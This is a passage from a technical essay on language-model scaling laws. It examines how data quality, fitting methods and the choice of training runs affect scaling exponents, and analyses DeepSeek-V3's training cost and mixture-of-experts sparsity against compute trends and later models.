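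*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) argued that data quality depends on the task. The researchers selected web documents that resembled the questions in ten standard benchmarks, and trained 53 models on each of several datasets to compare selection methods. Models trained on their selection needed about half the compute to match the benchmark scores from a strong existing filter, and about a fifth to match those from unfiltered text. Three methods that all produced good models had only 19% of the documents in their top tenth in common. The best amount of filtering also changed with scale, from keeping the top 3% of the text at $10^{20}$ operations to keeping the top 30% at $10^{23}$, although the second figure is an extrapolation from runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$. A dataset that is better for a small model can therefore be worse for a large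 one, which makes it hard to rank datasets by quality and then look for a trend in the exponent.

### Whether the shifts come from the data or the fit

The last column of the QualityPajama table suggests that its fits may be unreliable. The five estimates of E, the loss that remains at any scale, are between 0.05 and 0.50, while fits to Chinchilla's runs put it at about 1.7 to 1.8. When a fit puts E too low, the other two terms have to make up the difference by shrinking slowly, which requires small exponents. In these five fits β is between 0.16 and 0.23, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and a low β reduces the exponent for model size. The fits for the rewritten datasets, which used longer runs, put E between 1.4 and 1.5 and β at around 0.3.

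Ardalani and colleagues checked for this problem across 299 pairs of training and test sets, and found that the standard fit put E below 0.1 in 59% of cases. The share was 82% in cases with fewer than 30 runs, but only 26% in those with more than 45. When they added a penalty that pulled E towards a target based on the entropy of the test text, the share of near-zero estimates fell to 3%. The differences between filters remained, and the team concluded that the data had caused them.

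That conclusion may be too strong. The target is 0.05 times the entropy of single tokens, converted to the units of the loss. For English text, with an entropy of roughly 10 bits per token, the target is about 0.35. The penalty therefore keeps E away from zero but doesn't bring it close to 1.8, and the exponent might still shift differently with a realistic value of E. DeepSeek's method is less vulnerable to this error because an IsoFLOP fit finds the best model size at each budget without estimating E. QualityPajama has far more runs but depends on a more fragile fit, so neither study settles which way the exponent moves.

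A fit can also go wrong because of which runs a lab chooses. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined what happens when all the runs have the same number of tokens per parameter, k. Then D = kN, and if α and β are equal the Chinchilla formula reduces to

$$L = E + \frac{A + B/k^{\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The runs determine only the sum in the numerator. Many pairs of A and B give the same sum and fit the data equally well, but they predict different losses at other ratios, and so different best splits. In practice α and β differ slightly, which helps a little to tell A and B apart, though training at widely spaced ratios helps much more.

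The team turned this into a test that a lab can apply before training anything. A design passes if its ratios are spread widely enough that the least certain combination of A and B is at most about ten times as uncertain as the most certain one. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. Most of the failures missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. When a design fails, its runs determine the split poorly, though the published answer may still be right. Passing doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since DeepMind published faulty constants from Chinchilla's runs, which pass.

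Kricheli and colleagues tested how much the choice of runs matters by training small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, in two arrangements. One used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other paired each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of text. The second arrangement predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the exponent for model size was 0.36 with the first arrangement and 0.68 with the second. This gap is larger than the one that filtering produced in QualityPajama, even though both arrangements used the same text and formula. But the fit that gave 0.68 had reduced E to zero, so neither number is a good estimate. In five public collections of larger, fully trained models, the more varied selections of runs predicted better in only 47% of comparisons.

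One of the designs that failed belongs to MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models that Hu and colleagues described in 2024. They reported that the best amount of data is 192 tokens per parameter, almost ten times the Chinchilla rule. Kricheli and colleagues point out that the runs behind this figure covered only 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The recommended ratio is three times the highest one tested, and by the coverage test, the split could be up to 18 times as uncertain as the overall trend. The 192 figure is therefore not reliable evidence about MiniCPM's data. DeepSeek and QualityPajama are not among the 24 designs, but both probably do better on this test. DeepSeek varied the ratio at every budget, as DeepMind did, and QualityPajama's runs combine many model sizes with many amounts of text.

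### Farseer and a more flexible formula

Even well-chosen runs can give misleading exponents if the formula has the wrong form. In Farseer, the 2025 sequel to the Step Law study, Li and colleagues replaced the Chinchilla formula with one in which the exponent of the data term varies with model size. They trained about 1,000 models to fit it. The subset that Kricheli and colleagues could classify spans 0.3 to 2,570 tokens per parameter and easily passes their test.

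Farseer's best-known result is a "433%" reduction in extrapolation error compared with Chinchilla's formula. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the percentage is presumably relative to Farseer's own error. If so, Chinchilla's error was 5.3 times as large as Farseer's, which is an 81% reduction when measured the usual way, relative to Chinchilla's error.

It is less clear how much of this comes from linking model size and data. Videau and colleagues used Farseer's runs as the second test of their own formula, which links the two in a simpler way. At the largest scale, their formula did barely better than Chinchilla's, so linking model size and data does not by itself bring a large improvement. Extra terms also make a formula harder to fit, and Kricheli and colleagues show that they increase the need for runs with varied ratios of data to model size.

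If Farseer's formula is right, the best split between model size and data would not follow a single power of compute, and the exponent a lab measures would depend on the sizes of its models as well as on its data. Two labs could then get different exponents from identical data because one had trained larger models, so the dispute over data quality would also need restating.

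## What DeepSeek-V3's low training cost shows about scaling laws

DeepSeek fitted its scaling law to dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and many people took this as a sign that the old cost curves no longer held.

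### What the $5.576 million covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's training time as 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. This is the rental value of the final run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes all earlier research and test runs on architecture, algorithms and data. It presumably also excludes the cost of developing the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason during post-training.

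Estimates of the wider cost are rough. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, head of the rival lab Anthropic, repeated a report that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, but said he couldn't be certain it was true. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. At the same average price, they would cost about $40 million to buy.

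The figures for the run itself are consistent with each other. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and attention adds roughly 14%. Excluding attention, each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second, a third of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic and an ordinary rate for a large run. Outsiders can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek published the weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens, as Amodei pointed out.

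### What the compute bought

The closest comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, the dense model that Meta released five months earlier. DeepSeek tested the base versions of both models in its own evaluation system.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405B | 37B |
| Total parameters | 405B | 671B |
| Training tokens | 15.6T | 14.8T |
| Training compute, as 6ND | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
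| Loss on the Pile, bits per byte | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |

Llama used between eleven and twelve times as much compute as V3, but its loss on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, was only 1.1% lower. If loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.048}$, as it did for DeepSeek's models of early 2024, Llama could have matched V3's loss with about 20% less compute than it used, which is still nine times what V3 used.

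V3 did better on mathematics and code than expected from its loss, and DeepSeek had raised the share of both in the training text. It had also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time. In a test on a model with 21 billion active parameters, this changed the loss on the Pile by only 0.001 but raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, an improvement that a scaling law for loss would not predict.

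The MoE design accounts for nearly all the difference in operations. Each layer of V3 after the first three has 256 small sub-networks called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and another expert processes every token.

FP8 arithmetic represents numbers with 8 bits instead of 16, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations without changing how many there are. In DeepSeek's trials on two smaller models, using FP8 changed the loss by less than 0.25%. But V3's overall training speed was no higher than good 16-bit training achieves on similar chips, probably because training an MoE model requires sending so much data between machines. DeepSeek estimated that this communication would take about as long as the computation, and wrote scheduling software to run the two at the same time. It published no full-scale run without FP8, so nobody can say how much each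 measure helped reduce the cost to $5.576 million.

V3's attention design makes the model much cheaper to run but has very little effect on the cost of training it. While writing an answer, a model keeps a record of every earlier token. V3 compresses this record to 576 numbers per layer for each token, whereas ordinary attention with the same dimensions would store 32,768.

### Which parameters to count

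In the Chinchilla formula, the parameter count N determines both how much a model can learn and how much compute each token takes. An MoE model separates the two because each token uses only some of the parameters. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, far above the Chinchilla optimum, but only 22 per total parameter, which is almost exactly the optimum.

Neither V3's active parameter count nor its total count predicts its loss well. Chinchilla's corrected formula gives a loss of 1.950 for a dense model with 37 billion parameters trained on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, and 1.886 for one with 671 billion. It gives 1.892 for Llama 3.1 405B. V3's loss on the Pile was 1.1% above Llama's, which corresponds to about 1.913 on this scale. The formula gives that loss for a dense model with about 135 billion parameters. The conversion is rough because it ignores differences between the two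 labs' data, but V3's loss clearly falls between the predictions from the two counts.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used V3's total parameter count to argue that the model still follows earlier scaling laws. At twenty training tokens per parameter, its 671 billion parameters would need 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. This agreement is weak evidence, because twenty tokens per parameter is the optimum for models that use every parameter on every token. V3 uses only about one in eighteen, so there is no reason to expect its optimum to be the same ratio.

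Press also predicted V3's training compute from the model's dimensions and got $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. This is close to the true figure partly because two errors offset each other. He counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of the usual two, and he assumed training passages of 32,000 tokens, while DeepSeek used about 4,000 for pre-training. With both corrected, his formula gives $3.7 \times 10^{24}$, which agrees with the estimate above once attention is included. So V3 used the amount of compute expected for a model of its shape. This doesn't show whether its loss was unusually low for the money, which is what people meant when they said it had broken the curve.

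### Adding sparsity to the law

Researchers who fit scaling laws to MoE models treat sparsity as a separate variable. One common measure of sparsity is the number of experts divided by the number active for each token, which is 32 for V3. The researchers train models at several levels of sparsity and compare how much compute it takes to reach the same loss at each level.

Moonshot, another Chinese lab, did this for its 2025 model Kimi K2. It kept eight experts active and varied the total. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than models with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than at 16, and 1.15 times less than at 32. A power law through the two ends of this range is

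$$C_{\text{needed}} \propto S^{-0.29}$$

where S is the sparsity. Doubling the number of experts therefore saves a little under a fifth of the compute. Moonshot chose 48 for K2, because further experts would have made the system harder to run.

Ant Group's Ling team compared MoE models with dense ones in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured how many times more compute a dense model needs to match an MoE model. This ratio grew as a power law as the share of active parameters shrank, and it also grew with the compute budget. Mid-sized experts gave the best results. To test the law, the team trained an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on one trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, although the MoE model used less than a seventh of the compute.

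The Ling result implies that a fixed conversion between MoE and dense models won't work. V3 seems to be equivalent to a dense model with 135 billion parameters, but that number would be different at another compute budget, even with the same proportion of active parameters.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

The comparison with Llama is the best argument that V3 cost less to train than earlier trends predicted. V3 came out only five months after Llama, the largest open dense model, and matched or beat it on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's progress seems to have alarmed investors. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

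But the gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 reflects differences in how the two models were designed and trained, and only part of it is progress made in the five months between their releases. DeepSeek's previous model, V2, was already an MoE model in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 came out. Much of the ninefold saving was therefore available to Meta, which had chosen a dense design.

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was on trend. He guessed that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were cutting the cost of training a model of given quality about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models. On those estimates, it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as a year-old American model. He put the cost of one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

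Amodei's own dates give a lower figure than eight. He described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and a fourfold annual decline in cost over that period comes to a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling it for the difference in quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range. Amodei runs a competitor and was defending export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play V3 down, and both of his factors are guesses.

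Comparing V3 with DeepSeek's earlier V2 tests Amodei's view that V3 was roughly on trend, and depends less on Amodei himself. V2 had 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so V3 used about 3.2 times as much compute. Loss on the Pile fell from 0.606 bits per byte for V2 to 0.548 for V3. With the scaling exponent of 0.048, an improvement that large would normally take eight times the compute. The remaining factor of 2.5 would then come from better methods and data over about seven months, a rate of nearly fivefold a year. This supports Amodei's view, though the trend was very fast.

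Longer-run estimates are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. Its own reconstruction accounts for a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. V3 was ahead of both rates, but they describe an earlier decade and exclude hardware improvements.

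### A lower curve or a steeper one

A better recipe can lower the curve of loss against compute, so that it saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. It can also make the curve steeper, so that the saving grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues describe both cases with a compute-equivalent gain, f(C), the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method that uses C. Suppose that the loss above its floor is $KC^{-\gamma}$ with the old method and $K'C^{-\gamma'}$ with the new one. Then

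$$f(C) = \left(\frac{K}{K'}\right)^{1/\gamma'} C^{\,1-\gamma/\gamma'}$$

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing.

V3 is a single model, so it can show that DeepSeek's curve was lower than Meta's at around $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations but not that it was steeper. A line through V2 and V3 has a slope of 0.086, against 0.048 for DeepSeek's earlier models, but this could reflect either a steeper curve or the old slope with a one-off 2.5-fold gain in efficiency between the two models. DeepSeek also improved its data in the meantime.

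Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how a lab could separate an algorithm's contribution from that of extra compute. He guesses that labs usually test a new recipe at a new, larger budget and ask how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match it. If the gain grows with scale, this method attributes to the algorithm some improvement that came partly from the extra compute. He suggests also running the new recipe at the old budget. In his invented example, the gain is about 3 at the larger budget and 2.5 at the old one. For V3, this would mean training its recipe with V2's compute.

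Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on very small models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern Transformer, the standard design for language models, with an early version that lacked four later improvements. The two curves had almost the same exponent, so the improvements had only lowered the curve. The switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had made it steeper. The gain from that switch rose from a factor of 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, that switch and the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation rule account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

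They did not test MoE, however. They took a constant twofold gain from earlier papers, which would make MoE another improvement that only lowers the curve. The Ling study found that the gain grows with compute, and its evidence is better on this point because it measured MoE directly and used much larger models. V3's design therefore probably made the curve somewhat steeper, though V3's own results can't confirm this.

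### Larger models since V3

Amodei also predicted that labs would spend any savings on larger models, and DeepSeek has done so. *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the sizes of the latest models. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
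| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236B | 21B | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671B | 37B | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% |

From V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold, but active parameters grew by only a third. DeepSeek's next models look more expensive. Huxiu cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is training a model with about 2 trillion parameters, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company plans to reach 8 trillion. If an 8-trillion-parameter model activated the same share of its parameters as V4-Pro, it would use about 245 billion per token, more than six times as many as V3.

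Moonshot attributes K3's 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2 to greater sparsity and other changes in architecture. K3 activates 16 of 896 experts, a sparsity ratio of 56, compared with 48 for K2. By K2's sparsity law, this increase should save only about 4% of the compute, so it can explain little of the gain. The K3 team also concluded that it had neglected pre-training. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), the team wrote that quick gains from letting models compute for longer when answering had hidden the problem.

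Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, argues for comparing models by FLOPs instead of parameters. *从数参数到算算力*, a TMTPost (钛媒体) article that the site labels as AI-generated, summarises his view by equating parameters with knowledge and FLOPs with intelligence. The article cites Google's Switch Transformer, an early MoE model. At equal compute, one version of it beat a dense model by 6.2 points on trivia questions but lost by 2.7 points on science questions that need multi-step reasoning.

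Total parameters are a poor guide to an MoE model's cost. But FLOPs alone don't reliably rank models by ability, since V3 scored 12.6 points higher than Llama on MATH with far less compute. Tang's other example is GLM-5.3, which has the same 753 billion parameters as its predecessor, 40 billion of them active. After another month of post-training, its score on a combined index of benchmarks rose from 53 to 60. The article doesn't give the amount of compute used in that month, so the example shows that post-training helps, but not that FLOPs are the right measure.

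In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pre-training losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, according to Jiqizhixin (机器之心) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, or at most about 30 times as many as V3. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. The figure for Claude models, like the $5.576 million for V3, covers only the final training run, which is part of what a lab uses.

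Kaplan's figures also show that models can improve a lot without a lower pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which none of the scaling laws discussed here covers.
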